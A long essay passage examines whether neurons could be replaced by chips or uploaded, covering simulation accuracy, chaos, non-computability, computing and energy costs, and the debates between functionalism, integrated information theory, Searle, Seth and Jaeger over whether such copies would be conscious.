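With 1 ms steps, the model fires slightly late because V is only 14.99 mV at 27 ms and the model can't fire until the next step, at 28 ms. Smaller steps can bring the result as close as needed to the correct answer, but they require more computation. The physicist Mark Gubrud describes Moravec's surgeon as tuning the simulation until it predicts the neurons' firing "exactly". Moravec asked only for an almost perfect match, and a stepwise program can't be guaranteed to do better.

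Even in the 0.1 ms program, each interval between pulses is about 0.026 ms too short. After 1,000 pulses, or about 28 seconds, the program is 26 ms ahead, which is nearly a whole interval. But it still fires 36 times a second, as it should.

### When small errors grow

The leak makes some errors fade. If two copies of this neuron start 1 mV apart, they are 0.37 mV apart 20 ms later. The threshold can make other errors grow. With a drive of 14.9 mV the neuron never fires, and with 15.1 mV it fires about ten times a second. Each pulse then affects many other neurons, some of which are also close to their thresholds.

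In a network like this, a tiny difference can keep growing until two runs that began almost identically no longer match in any detail. Mathematicians call this chaos. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a detailed plan for uploading, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) note that a system of just three neurons can be chaotic and think it very plausible that the brain is too.

Chaos makes small errors grow so quickly that nobody could make a simulated brain precise enough to stay in step with the original for an afternoon. Suppose, for illustration, that timing errors double every 10 ms. An error of a thousandth of a millisecond would then grow to a whole millisecond in a tenth of a second. Making the first error a million times smaller would delay this by only another fifth of a second.

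A living brain could not meet that standard either. If you could run the same brain twice from the same starting point, the random jostling of its molecules would soon make the two runs differ. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore allow an emulation to depart from the original as long as it stays within the range of behaviour one would expect from the original, given the same noise. Similarly, a climate model can correctly predict how wet Oxford's Novembers will be without predicting whether it will rain there on a particular day in ten years' time.

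They suggest that a model might qualify if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. That may not be enough. Noise makes a pulse late about as often as early, but the 5 ms program makes every pulse early and fires 40 times a second instead of 36. If every chip in a brain had a small bias in the same direction, the person might behave as if on a mild drug, even if noise could explain the timing of any single pulse.

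A patient would also want more than a brain that behaves like a typical human's. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that behaves and learns as humans generally do from one that resembles a particular person's brain more than anyone else's and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. The second standard is stricter, but it doesn't require matching every pulse.

### What no program can compute

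Someone who says software can't specify what neurons do might mean no program would give the right answers, however long it ran. They might mean a program would work but no machine could run it fast enough. Or they might mean a suitable program is possible but nobody knows how to write it. People often confuse these claims, although the evidence for each is different.

Some problems cannot be solved by any program. The standard example is the halting problem, which Inference's *The Mind in Its Place* explains. No program can take any other program, along with its input, and always determine correctly whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write another that used it to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite. *The Mind in Its Place* claims that consciousness is non-computable too, but that claim is about experience, and a replacement chip only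 has to get the signals right.

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. Given enough time and tape, it can compute anything an ordinary digital computer can. Sandberg and Bostrom rely on the physical Church-Turing thesis, the unproven claim that such a machine can also compute anything a physical system can.

The physicist Roger Penrose argued in a 1989 book that human mathematicians do something no program can. Kurt Gödel had proved that a program's rules for proving things about whole numbers leave some true statement unproved if they cover ordinary arithmetic and never lead to a contradiction. A mathematician who studies the rules can construct such a statement and see that it is true. Penrose inferred that she is not following those rules, or any other program's, and that her brain must do something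 non-computable.

The usual reply is that she can see that the statement is true only if she knows that the rules never lead to a contradiction. If her own reasoning followed an immensely long set of rules, she couldn't check that, and people do contradict themselves. So she could be running a program and be unable to see that the statement it can't prove is true.

Penrose looked for the non-computable process in quantum physics. Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence that quantum effects matter to thought beyond their role in ordinary chemistry. They cite estimates that delicate quantum states in neurons would last less than a trillionth of a second, far too short a time to affect firing, though defenders of the idea reply that something in the cell may protect them. Even then, Penrose would need new physics beyond ordinary quantum physics, because a conventional computer can simulate a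 quantum one if it has enormous amounts of time and memory.

*Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) describes a theoretical way past Turing's limit that does not involve quantum effects. It studies networks of simple artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results, and passes on the total, or 0 if the total is negative and 1 if it is above 1. Such a network can compute only what a Turing machine can if all its weights are ordinary fractions, but it can compute more if even one weight is a suitable number with endless, unpatterned digits.

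The network can do this because its weight already contains the answers. For example, the weight's first digit could be 1 if the first program on some list eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't, its second digit could do the same for the second program, and so on. A network that could read these digits would solve the halting problem for every program on the list. Siegelmann and Sontag used a more compact code, in which the digits describe a circuit for inputs of each length, and a fixed network of roughly 1,000 neurons finds the right circuit and runs it. The weight has to be a number that no program can calculate, so pi would not work.

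In *Computation Beyond the Turing Limit*, Siegelmann (1995) conjectured that a related chaotic system describes real physical phenomena. Her idealization assumes an environment without noise. She also points out that following the system for q steps requires no more than q bits of precision. This makes the model more realistic, but it also means that an ordinary program can do the same job for any fixed number of steps, by cutting the weight off after enough digits to leave an ordinary fraction. Siegelmann and Sontag accept that fractions would give the same qualitative behaviour over any finite time, and say that only the long-term behaviour depends on the true values. For a human life of 100 years, at a thousand steps a second, the weight would need at most about three trillion bits, which would fit on a good laptop.

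Noise makes the extra digits even less useful. Sandberg and Bostrom mention background noise of tens of microvolts in electrical recordings from the brain. A neuron's voltage swings by about 100 millivolts when it fires. If noise hides any difference smaller than 10 microvolts, the voltage has about 10,000 distinguishable levels, or 13 bits. Siegelmann's guarantee would then cover only 13 steps.

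UMass' *Super-Turing Computation*, from Siegelmann's group, describes a network that has access to the special number only through random zeros and ones, as if from a biased coin whose bias is a number with endless digits. The network still has some power beyond Turing's limit, but each further bit of the bias takes about four times as many flips to detect. At a thousand flips a second, detecting 20 bits would take about 35 years, and the bias would have to stay fixed to one part in a million for that whole time. Synapses are poor candidates for supplying such a steady bias because they change with use.

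Cabessa and Siegelmann (2014) claim that networks whose weights change over time have the full extra power. They place no constraint on how the weights change, so the changes can bring in information that no program could calculate.

None of this proves that brains stay within Turing's limit. Siegelmann has suggested that exceeding it might explain why biological intelligence is superior. Sandberg and Bostrom agree that a clear example of a person doing something non-computable would rule out emulation on an ordinary computer, but nobody has produced one.

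### The price of detail

The amount of computation required is a more serious obstacle. Sandberg and Bostrom list levels of detail for modeling a brain and estimate how many arithmetic operations per second each would need to run as fast as the brain itself. The last column here shows their figures divided by 100 billion neurons, which is the load on a single nanocomputer.

| Level | What the model includes | Whole brain | Per neuron |
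|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The firing of each neuron and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 10⁷ |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a cell | 10²² | 10¹¹ |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁴ |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁵ |
| 8 | Also the states of groups of linked proteins | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁶ |
| 9 | Also where in the cell those groups are | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁹ |
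| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 10³² |

Level 4 includes the integrate-and-fire neuron and assumes time steps of 1 ms. Level 6 divides the brain into 10¹⁶ compartments and tracks 100 chemicals in each. Each chemical takes 1,000 operations to update and is updated 10,000 times a second, for a total of 10²⁵ operations a second. The inputs for level 4 seem to multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the printed figure, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any of these estimates.

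In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most of the experts thought that level 4, 5 or 6 would be enough. Two were more optimistic, and two thought that the first emulations might need parts of level 8 or 9. Nobody had built an emulation that could test these opinions.

El Capitan, in California, is one of the fastest publicly ranked supercomputers and does a little under 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The largest AI data centres of 2026 each hold hundreds of thousands of chips, and each chip does more than 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, for a total of roughly 10²¹ per centre. If only arithmetic mattered, such a centre could run a level 4 brain, but it would be about ten times too slow for level 5 and ten thousand times too slow for level 6. In practice, the chips would also have to exchange an enormous number of messages about which neurons had fired.

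AI Impacts used a different method and reached a lower figure, between about 10¹⁶ and 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. It estimated how much communication goes on in a brain and assumed that the ratio of communication to arithmetic is the same in brains as in computers. It had not investigated whether this assumption was right. A program that imitates a brain may also need far more operations than the brain itself performs.

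Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated when a million dollars would buy enough computing power for each level. For level 5, they estimated 2033 if computing power per dollar followed the supercomputer trend and 2068 if it followed the trend for ordinary computers. Under the supercomputer trend, a million dollars would have bought 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2019. El Capitan, a later supercomputer, cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the slower trend looks like the better guide.

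An uploaded brain could run slowly until better machines were available, but a nanocomputer among living neurons has to keep up with its neighbours. A phone can perform the 10¹¹ operations a second that level 5 needs for each neuron, but it is much larger than a cell and uses far more power. The whole brain runs on about 20 watts. Present chips use around a trillionth of a joule for each operation, so a brain full of them running at level 5 would need 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Better chips would help only up to a point. Dividing 20 watts among 10²² operations a second leaves 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each operation, and Sandberg and Bostrom put the energy of random thermal noise at about twice that. Conventional computing can't work with so little energy. To avoid overheating the brain, a nanocomputer would therefore need a much simpler description of its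 neuron, or a very different way of computing.

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, makes a related argument about molecules. Simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computing. Cao accepts that computation may be universal in theory, but argues that a simulation can be so much less efficient than the original that the laws of nature make it impossible in the time and space available. She adds that speed is part of what makes a behaviour what it is; a simulated flinch that takes a week would not protect someone touching a hot stove.

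Her argument is decisive against level 10, where each neuron would need far more computing power than all the machines on Earth can provide. Whether it matters at level 5 or 6 depends on how much molecular detail a replacement can leave out. Engineers could also avoid the calculation by using real molecules to build a device that did the same thing, but they would then be growing something close to an artificial cell.

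### A neuron has no specification

Even a program that needs little computing power is useless if nobody can work out what should be in it. When engineers replace a part in a computer, they can look up what it is supposed to do. Schulman (*Why Minds Are Not Like Computers*, 2009) points out that nobody designed the neuron, so nobody can supply its specification. Engineers have to infer one from what they observe, and they can never be completely sure that it is right.

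The integrate-and-fire equation shows how easily they could go wrong. A second neuron might have a time constant of 40 ms and a threshold of 10 mV. With a drive of 20 mV, it fires after 40 ln 2 = 27.7 ms, the same as the first. Someone who recorded only the pulses at that drive could not tell the two neurons apart. With a drive of 14 mV, the first neuron never fires, while the second fires every 50 ms.

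A good experimenter would quickly tell these two apart by trying several drives. But a real neuron has thousands of synapses, responds to chemicals in the fluid around it, and changes over months, so no feasible set of tests could cover everything it might do. Tests can't reveal the effect of a chemical that nobody thought to vary. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators, chemicals that spread among neurons and change how they respond, and the number was still rising.

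Schulman asks how accurate the copy would have to be. Even if a duplicate processor were right 99.9 percent of the time, it would make a million mistakes a second when running a billion instructions a second, and most software would crash. He compares replacing neurons with inadequate chips to killing a person's brain cells one by one.

Neurons are noisy, yet the brain keeps working, so it presumably tolerates errors that would stop a processor. In a follow-up post for The New Atlantis, Schulman grants that low-level errors might have no overall effect, but says they might also add up to wild differences in behaviour. He adds that nobody knows which details are harmless noise. Uncertainty alone is not a reason to give up on replacing neurons, since surgeons replace heart valves without a designer's specification. But a valve has a much simpler job, and surgeons can see whether it leaks.

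Schulman also objects that Minsky's scheme would let builders copy a brain without understanding its mind. He compares this to following a long list of instructions, each as simple as deciding whether two numbers are equal, without discovering that you are sorting book titles. Conscious Entities' *on the level about computers and minds* (2009) summarizes his view as being that an attempt at such low levels has already failed. That may be true if the aim is to explain thought, but it doesn't count against the simulation's accuracy, because the instructions still sort the titles correctly.

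### Whether brains have layers

Schulman's main objection is that brains lack the structure that makes software portable. A computer has layers, from the windows on the screen down through programming languages and logic gates to transistors. Each layer is "causally closed", meaning that one can explain everything it does without mentioning the layers above or below. Engineers designed the layers this way so that they could replace one without disturbing the others, which is why the same program can run on machines with very different circuits.

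Scientists divide the brain into molecules, cells and thoughts to help them understand it, but nobody designed the brain, and Schulman sees no reason to think it is really divided that way. He calls the mind a "tangled hierarchy", in which mind and brain alter each other. Anyone copying it would have to copy every level involved. Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014) contains a similar complaint, that software moves easily between computers while each human mind has so far stayed with one brain.

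In the comments under the follow-up post, Gubrud answered that a computer can simulate a jet engine, although a jet engine is not a computer and contains no program. This seems right, because a program can follow the laws governing a neuron if those laws are computable, whether or not the neuron itself contains a program. Moravec's and Minsky's proposals don't depend on minds being software, although both sometimes wrote as if minds were programs ready to be moved to new hardware.

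A practical emulation depends on scale separation, the condition behind Minsky's argument that a copy could leave out most details. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser. Enormous numbers of atoms interact with light in a laser, but physicists can predict how the beam grows and fades without tracking the atoms. Physicists can't ignore the small scales in a turbulent fluid, because small swirls keep affecting large ones.

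This is a weaker condition than having closed layers. A replacement part doesn't need a complete description of the physical system, which, as Schulman rightly says, must include its lower levels. Scale separation is also compatible with chaos. A jostled molecule may change which of several ordinary things a person says next, and the person can still be recognisably himself. Leaving out the molecules is a problem when it changes what is ordinary for him.

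The tangle between levels that Schulman describes is also less of a problem than it seems. A few drinks change how a person thinks by changing how neurons respond, so a model of a drinker's brain has to include whatever alcohol acts on. The model may therefore have to go down from level 4 to level 6, but that doesn't show that every level matters. Computers still have layers even though damaged transistors affect software.

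Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several places where a separation might lie. A model might replace each synapse's chemistry with a simple rule, or track concentrations instead of individual molecules. Less probably, it could treat small columns of neurons as single units. They do not claim to have shown that any of these would work, and they accept that whole-brain emulation is not feasible if no such separation exists. Cao thinks the brain fits the philosopher William Wimsatt's description of a "causal thicket," a system in which no single scale is clearly the right one.

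Schulman reports that the futurist Ray Kurzweil isn't worried about which level of detail is needed, because having to model the brain below the neuron might delay the project by only a decade or two. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures fit that estimate for the step from level 5 to level 6, but not for the step from level 6 to single molecules. In their data, computing power per dollar grew tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years, depending on the kind of computer. At that rate, the thousandfold increase needed to go from level 5 to level 6 would take another 11 to 19 years. Going from level 6 to single molecules would take another 67 to 115 years, if computers could keep improving that fast for so long.

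## Whether the right program would be enough for a mind

Suppose someone overcomes these obstacles, writes a program that calculates everything neurons do to one another, and runs it on a fast enough machine. The machine would then behave as the original brain did. Functionalists expect it to have a mind too, but they have not yet explained which computations matter. Brains locate sounds, judge distances and process language, and *Does neural computation feel like something?* notes that it is unclear why some levels of this processing come with experience while others do not.

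Some opponents think experience depends on how a machine's physical parts affect one another, and running a program doesn't necessarily reproduce those interactions. Others think only living things, or things organized much like them, can have experience.

### Measuring integration

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, is the most precise version of the view that a mind depends on its physical parts. It identifies consciousness with a system's physical cause-effect structure, not with the program the system runs.

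Tononi and his colleagues reason from the features of experience to its physical basis. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) list five features they think every experience has: it exists for the person having it, is this experience and no other, forms a single whole, has definite limits, and has a structure. They infer that the physical system behind an experience must have the same five features in the way its parts affect one another.

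*Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (Moon and Pae, 2018) explains wholeness with the example of a digital camera. Its thousands of light detectors can record an enormous number of different scenes, but no detector affects any other. If someone cut the sensor in half, each half would still record its part of the scene. The parts of a brain affect one another so much that cutting them apart might ruin the whole brain's performance.

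We can measure this in a simple system of two switches, A and B. At every step, each switch takes on the state the other has just had. If A is now on and B is off, then A must have been off and B on. From the present state, we can identify which of four possible earlier states the system was in, which is two bits of information. If we cut the wire from A to B and feed B random noise instead, we can still work out B's earlier state from A, but we can't learn anything about A's earlier state from B, so we lose one bit. Cutting the other wire instead would also lose one bit.

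The score is the loss from the least damaging cut, so in this simplified calculation the pair scores one bit. If no wire ran from B back to A, a cut in that direction would cause no loss and the score would be zero, however much A signalled to B. Any network whose connections all run one way, called a feed-forward network, therefore scores zero as a whole.

A brain contains many overlapping groups of parts. IIT attributes experience only to the group that scores highest, at whatever scale it does so, and Tononi calls such a group a complex. If the highest-scoring group in your head is a large part of your cerebral cortex, IIT implies that this part is conscious and that its individual neurons have no experiences of their own.

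### Why a simulated brain would score low

An experimenter could find out how a system's parts affect one another by setting them to chosen states and recording what happens next. In a computer, the parts an experimenter can set are transistors and wires. A simulated neuron is a set of numbers in memory, and it has effects only through those transistors and wires. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, compare it to a simulated giant star, which does not bend space around the computer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory requires "physical, not merely functional, integration".

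The hardware would probably score low because each transistor connects directly to only a few others. Tononi and Koch suspect that a computer simulating a brain would break up into many tiny complexes with low scores. Even a program that included every feedback loop in the cortex would not add any feedback loops to the hardware.

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, analysed a small system of simple on-off units and a basic stored-program computer that simulates it. According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), which summarizes the case, the original system has four logic gates and the computer has 117, or about 29 for each gate it simulates. The four gates form a single complex. The computer does everything they do, but as a whole it scores zero. Small groups of gates inside it, such as the memory registers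 and the clock, score above zero, but their cause-effect structures would be the same whatever system the computer was simulating.

There are seven ways to divide four gates into two groups and about 8 × 10³⁴ ways to divide 117. Showing that the computer scores zero doesn't require checking them all, because one division that makes no difference to the system is enough. To show that a brain scores high, someone would have to rule out every such division. In a 2015 version of *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch accept that nobody can calculate the exact score of a realistic system. The small computer's zero is therefore better established than the high score that IIT's supporters expect for the brain.

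Findlay and colleagues argue that their result holds whatever the simulated system does. They conclude that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain", without replicating our experience. Marshall and colleagues, who include several of the same people, are a little more cautious. They say that no computer is conscious because of the functions it performs, but that researchers still have to study whether one could be conscious because of its physical causes.

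Chalmers has asked why an ordinary computer could not be conscious if IIT is right. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains his question by saying that IIT describes conscious systems as automata, or sets of parts with rules for their next states, and that an ordinary computer can run such automata. The reply is that running an automaton does not give a computer the automaton's physical connections. A functionalist could respond by treating the memory cell that stands for P and the circuits that update it as one large part, and doing the same for Q, R and S. At that scale, the computer might seem to contain the four-gate system.

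IIT's supporters let a theorist count a group of gates as one large unit only if the group is itself integrated. Marshall and colleagues say that otherwise the theorist would be building something with integrated causal power out of components that lack it. The rule isn't obviously right. Water is liquid although none of its molecules is, so IIT's supporters need to explain why integration should be different.

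### One device per neuron

Moravec's surgeon moves the patient's brain into a computer beside the operating table. When one simulated neuron affects another there, the signal passes through memory and processors that all the neurons share, so the brain's separate physical connections are gone. If a surgeon instead replaced each neuron with its own device and connected the devices as the neurons were connected, the feedback loops of the cortex would remain physical loops.

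IIT's supporters do not object to silicon itself. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. According to *The Problem with Phi*, Tononi and Koch have said that an electronic device with connections and dynamics similar to the brain's would be conscious, but a conventional computer emulating the brain would not.

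But physical wiring between the devices may not be enough. Each nanocomputer might be a miniature stored-program computer, like the one with 117 gates. If its insides score zero as a whole, the rule about large units means that it cannot count as one unit, and the network may contain no brain-wide complex. A device whose internal parts all affected one another would have a better chance. Here is what seems to follow for three designs that would all produce the same behaviour:

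| Design | How one neuron's stand-in affects another's | What IIT implies |
|---|---|---|
| Upload on a central processor | Through shared memory and processors | Many tiny complexes, no human-like experience |
| A stored-program computer for each neuron | Through its own physical links | Probably no brain-wide complex, if each computer's insides are reducible |
| An integrated circuit of a different kind for each neuron, with no stored program | Through its own physical links | A brain-wide complex is possible |

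The patient could learn which design she had only from the manufacturer's drawings. She would also need to know which units of a living brain matter under IIT, and the theory's supporters have not settled whether these are neurons, synapses or groups of neurons. If they are synapses, one device per neuron might be too coarse.

The best evidence for IIT comes from sleeping, anaesthetized and brain-damaged people. Researchers send a magnetic pulse through the skull and record the brain's electrical response. In conscious people, the response is widespread and complex. When consciousness fades, the response either stays local or becomes the same everywhere. Tononi and Koch report that an index of this complexity was high in every conscious person tested by 2015 and dropped clearly in deep sleep and under several anaesthetics.

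This is good evidence that integration is related to consciousness in brains. It doesn't favour IIT over functionalism, because a sleeping brain loses physical and functional integration together. A simulated brain could have functional integration without physical integration, but nobody can yet build one, and its reports would be the same whichever theory was true.

### Tononi's digital twin

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, used gradual replacement to argue against IIT, with Tononi as the patient. Tiny robots enter his brain without his knowledge. They send each neuron's inputs to an outside computer, which simulates the neuron, and pass the simulation's output to the remaining living neurons. Once two connected neurons are both simulated, the link between them also becomes software. Shanahan chose an outside computer because replacing each neuron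 where it stood might have preserved the physical feedback that IIT requires.

The resulting patient, Twin Tononi, goes on defending IIT and insisting that he is conscious. Then somebody shows him a scan in which his own neurons are inactive. He could refuse to believe the scan, but then no amount of evidence would persuade him. He could conclude that he is not conscious, but Tononi and Koch call consciousness the one fact they are absolutely certain of, and the twin would be just as certain. Shanahan thinks the twin would have to drop his objection to functionalism. The real Tononi would then have to call his twin a zombie, meaning that he behaves like a conscious person but experiences nothing. Yet the twin would give all the same reasons as Tononi for being sure that he is conscious.

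A supporter of IIT can reply, as Schwitzgebel did about the half-replaced Joe, that everyone already expected the twin to say this. Shanahan therefore imagines that surgeons switch Tononi over to the digital brain, torture him, erase the memory and switch him back. If IIT is right, nobody has felt any pain, so a supporter should be glad to go through it for $10,000. Shanahan suspects that even the most dedicated and impoverished supporter would refuse. He is probably right, but someone who was 99 percent sure of IIT would still be accepting a one in a hundred chance of being tortured, so a refusal would mainly show how little people are willing to risk on a theory of consciousness.

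Shanahan's argument about self-knowledge is harder to answer. People do not discover that they are conscious by measuring the integrated information in their brains. The brain of Tononi's twin produces the same words with a much lower score, so the score seems to have nothing to do with why either man says "I am conscious". *Only what exists can cause* proposes that a conscious decision is the real cause of a person's action, while a computer's output comes from separate events among its transistors, "dust causing dust". Tononi's words and his twin's would then have different causes, but this still gives neither man a way to find out which of them he is.

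Shanahan concedes that functionalists have the same difficulty, since people can't observe their own functional organization from the inside either. He doesn't want to reject IIT outright, and thinks its measure may be useful even without its claim about what consciousness really is.

He also assumes that, according to IIT, Tononi's experience would fade gradually as the score fell, but IIT may imply a more abrupt change. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the brain, and Tononi and Koch predict that if someone weakened them gradually, one tiny change would suddenly split a single experience into two. Gradual replacement might similarly reach a point where the remaining living tissue scored higher by itself than together with the simulated part. The complex would then shrink to the living tissue in one step. One of Chalmers's arguments against a sudden change is that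 no known fundamental law contains such a jump, but IIT would be such a law if it were true.

### The unfolding argument

In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues published a more general objection to IIT, known as the unfolding argument. It relies on the fact that a feed-forward network can do anything that a network with feedback does over a limited time.

An engineer wants to build a lamp with one button, which turns the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on. She can use feedback, sending the lamp's present state back into the gate that sets its next state. Or she can build a chain of ten gates to cover ten moments. The first gate combines the lamp's starting state with the button's signal at the first moment and passes the result to the second gate, which combines it with the signal at the second moment, and so on. No gate receives anything from a later one, so the whole chain scores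 zero, but the lamp behaves as it would with feedback until the ten moments run out.

Scientists test theories of consciousness against what people say and do. A person and an unfolded copy of that person's brain would say and do the same things in every experiment, yet IIT implies that only the person is conscious. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories of this kind are either false or outside science.

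With time steps of a millisecond, unfolding a brain for an hour of behaviour would take 3.6 million copies of it, one after another. Moon and Pae worry that if unconscious systems could do everything we do, it is mysterious what experience is for, or why it evolved. A supporter of IIT can partly answer this by saying that evolution had to use feedback because an unfolded brain would not fit inside a skull.

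The extra resources that unfolding requires don't answer the unfolding argument, though. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) describes two circuits for operating a tollbooth, one with feedback and a positive score and the other feed-forward with a score of zero. Both have three bits, and each internal state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other, so the difference in score can't come from a difference in memory. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), by Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, gives similar examples, so IIT's supporters do not dispute that such pairs exist.

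Supporters of IIT dispute that behaviour is the only evidence of consciousness. In a 2019 reply to the unfolding argument, Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun called for a science of consciousness that goes beyond functionalism and behaviourism. IIT's supporters think a theory should begin with what each of us knows about experience from our own case. Marshall and colleagues propose to test IIT mainly on healthy adults, whose consciousness nobody doubts, and then to extend it to machines with as much confidence as the human tests justify.

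This is how scientists normally treat things they can't observe directly, and it is a fair answer to the charge that IIT is unscientific. But it helps less in choosing between IIT and functionalism, because if both theories fit the results of tests on healthy adults, those results can't show which theory to extend to an upload. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), the unfolding argument "remains debated".

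The argument also challenges some functionalists. Chalmers's principle covers systems with the same fine-grained functional organization, and a chain of 3.6 million brains is organized very differently from one brain with feedback. The principle therefore doesn't settle whether the chain is conscious. If Chalmers said it was not, Doerig's argument would apply to him too. Only people who think a mind is nothing more than the right outputs for the right inputs avoid the argument completely, and they have to accept the chain as a mind.

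### Simulated storms

Searle reached a similar verdict on simulated brains without using mathematics. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and the man follows the rules to produce answers good enough to convince them that he understands Chinese. He still understands none of it, and Searle thought that a computer running the same program would understand no more than he does. Searle saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand than to expect a simulated rainstorm to make anyone wet.

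Searle thought living tissue matters because it has the causal power to produce consciousness, as stomachs have the power to digest. He left it to biologists to discover which brain processes have this power. According to *Consciousness and Automated Reasoning* (2020), he objected to IIT on the grounds that information exists only relative to an observer, while consciousness does not. Koch and Tononi replied that they use "integrated information" to mean differences that a system makes to itself, whether or not anyone is observing.

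Functionalists usually answer the Chinese room by saying that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rules and records understands Chinese. They answer the rainstorm comparison by pointing out that simulating some things does produce them. A simulated calculator gives correct sums, and a simulated chess player can beat you at chess. Neither comparison proves anything, because the dispute is over whether a mind is more like a storm, as Searle thought, or a sum, as functionalists think.

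The comparison with rain is also a stronger objection to uploading than to gradual replacement. A device that releases neurotransmitter onto a living cell changes that cell, just as a weather simulation connected to a sprinkler could make people wet. Searle would still say that the device lacked the power to produce experience, but he could not say that it only simulated the neuron's effects on its neighbours.

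### What life might add

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, a forthcoming article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on properties of living matter that computation alone does not supply. He emphasizes that living things use energy to keep themselves alive. Brains constantly predict and regulate the state of the body, and Seth thinks that emotion and the basic feeling of being alive grow out of this process. He also doubts that anyone can separate what a brain does from what it is, the way engineers separate software from hardware. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present path but more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

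A functionalist can accept much of this. A patient with an artificial brain in a living body would still have a heartbeat to regulate and hunger to respond to, so gradual replacement would keep more of what Seth cares about than uploading would. Seth and the functionalist disagree about whether the metabolism of the neurons themselves matters. A good replacement would have to reproduce any effect that a neuron's energy supply has on its signals. If there is no such effect, the functionalist will ask why the energy supply should affect experience. Seth can answer that this assumes signals are all that matters. But his view gets only weak support from the fact that every known conscious being is alive, because they all have neurons too, and until recently nobody could have built anything else that talked.

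In *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness* (2025), Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru defend a position they call biological computationalism, which lies between Seth's and the functionalists'. They accept that brains compute but say they do so in an unusual way. Separate events, such as a neuron's pulses, occur within continuously changing voltages and chemical concentrations. Processes at different scales shape one another, so there is no clean division between a program and the machinery that runs it. The brain's limited energy supply also shapes how it computes at every scale.

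The functionalist reply depends on which of these properties is at issue. A digital program can in principle handle continuous change by taking smaller steps. If the scales really are inseparable, an efficient copy is impossible, whatever the truth about consciousness. The shortage of energy may explain why evolution produced brains like ours without being a requirement for every mind. Milinkovic and Aru think that a new kind of hardware might compute in the required way without living cells. This seems to leave room for a network of physical devices that exchange continuous signals, even if an upload on a conventional processor would not qualify.

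### Cells that build themselves

In *The Cyborg Myth* (2026), the biologist Jaeger makes the most sweeping case against both uploading and replacement. The property that matters to him is self-manufacture. A cell's enzymes help to make chains of amino acids, which fold properly into new proteins only if the fluid inside the cell has the right acidity and the right concentrations of salts and other chemicals. The cell's membrane maintains that fluid with proteins that pump substances in and out. Each process depends on what the others produce. The cell takes in food from outside but makes its own working parts. Jaeger calls this organizational closure.

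A computer cannot rebuild itself like this, because its software does not make its hardware. It could control the factory that makes its chips, but then something would have to make the factory. Minsky's self-copying assembly machine might be an exception if anyone could build one, but Jaeger knows of no such technology.

Jaeger, like Schulman, concludes that engineers replacing neurons could never be sure they had listed everything a neuron does. He adds that a neuron's abilities keep changing with its history and surroundings. He accuses Moravec and Chalmers of assuming that neurons affect one another only by sending standard pulses through fixed connections. This is unfair to Chalmers, whose chips handle chemical signals too.

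Jaeger thinks that a complete list of a neuron's functions is impossible even in principle, because the processes in a cell define one another in a circle. He compares this to "the biggest fish in the pond", a description that picks out one fish by referring to a group that includes it. But a program can easily find the biggest fish by comparing them all, so a circular definition doesn't by itself make something impossible to compute. Jaeger relies on the work of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no simulation captures everything an organism could ever do, though Jaeger admits that this work is controversial. Even if Rosen was right, a replacement neuron only has to match what one cell would do in one lifetime, not everything that cells might ever evolve to do.

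His second conclusion is that the patient could die or lose consciousness during a swap. Surgeons would have to replace neurons while the brain was running, and Jaeger says that any interruption would be lethal. That claim is too strong, because during some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and many of these patients wake up with their memories and personalities intact. Their cells stay alive throughout, however, so the operations show that a mind can survive a pause in signalling, but not that it can survive the loss of living tissue.

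A functionalist's main reply is that a replacement can do a part's job without coming into existence the same way. An artificial heart valve, for example, works without growing or repairing itself. To answer this, Jaeger needs a further argument that experience depends on self-manufacture. Bacteria manufacture themselves, and few people think they feel pain, so self-manufacture is at most one requirement for experience. Jaeger shows fairly convincingly that present computers are not organized like cells, but he gives much less reason to think that only things organized like cells can feel.

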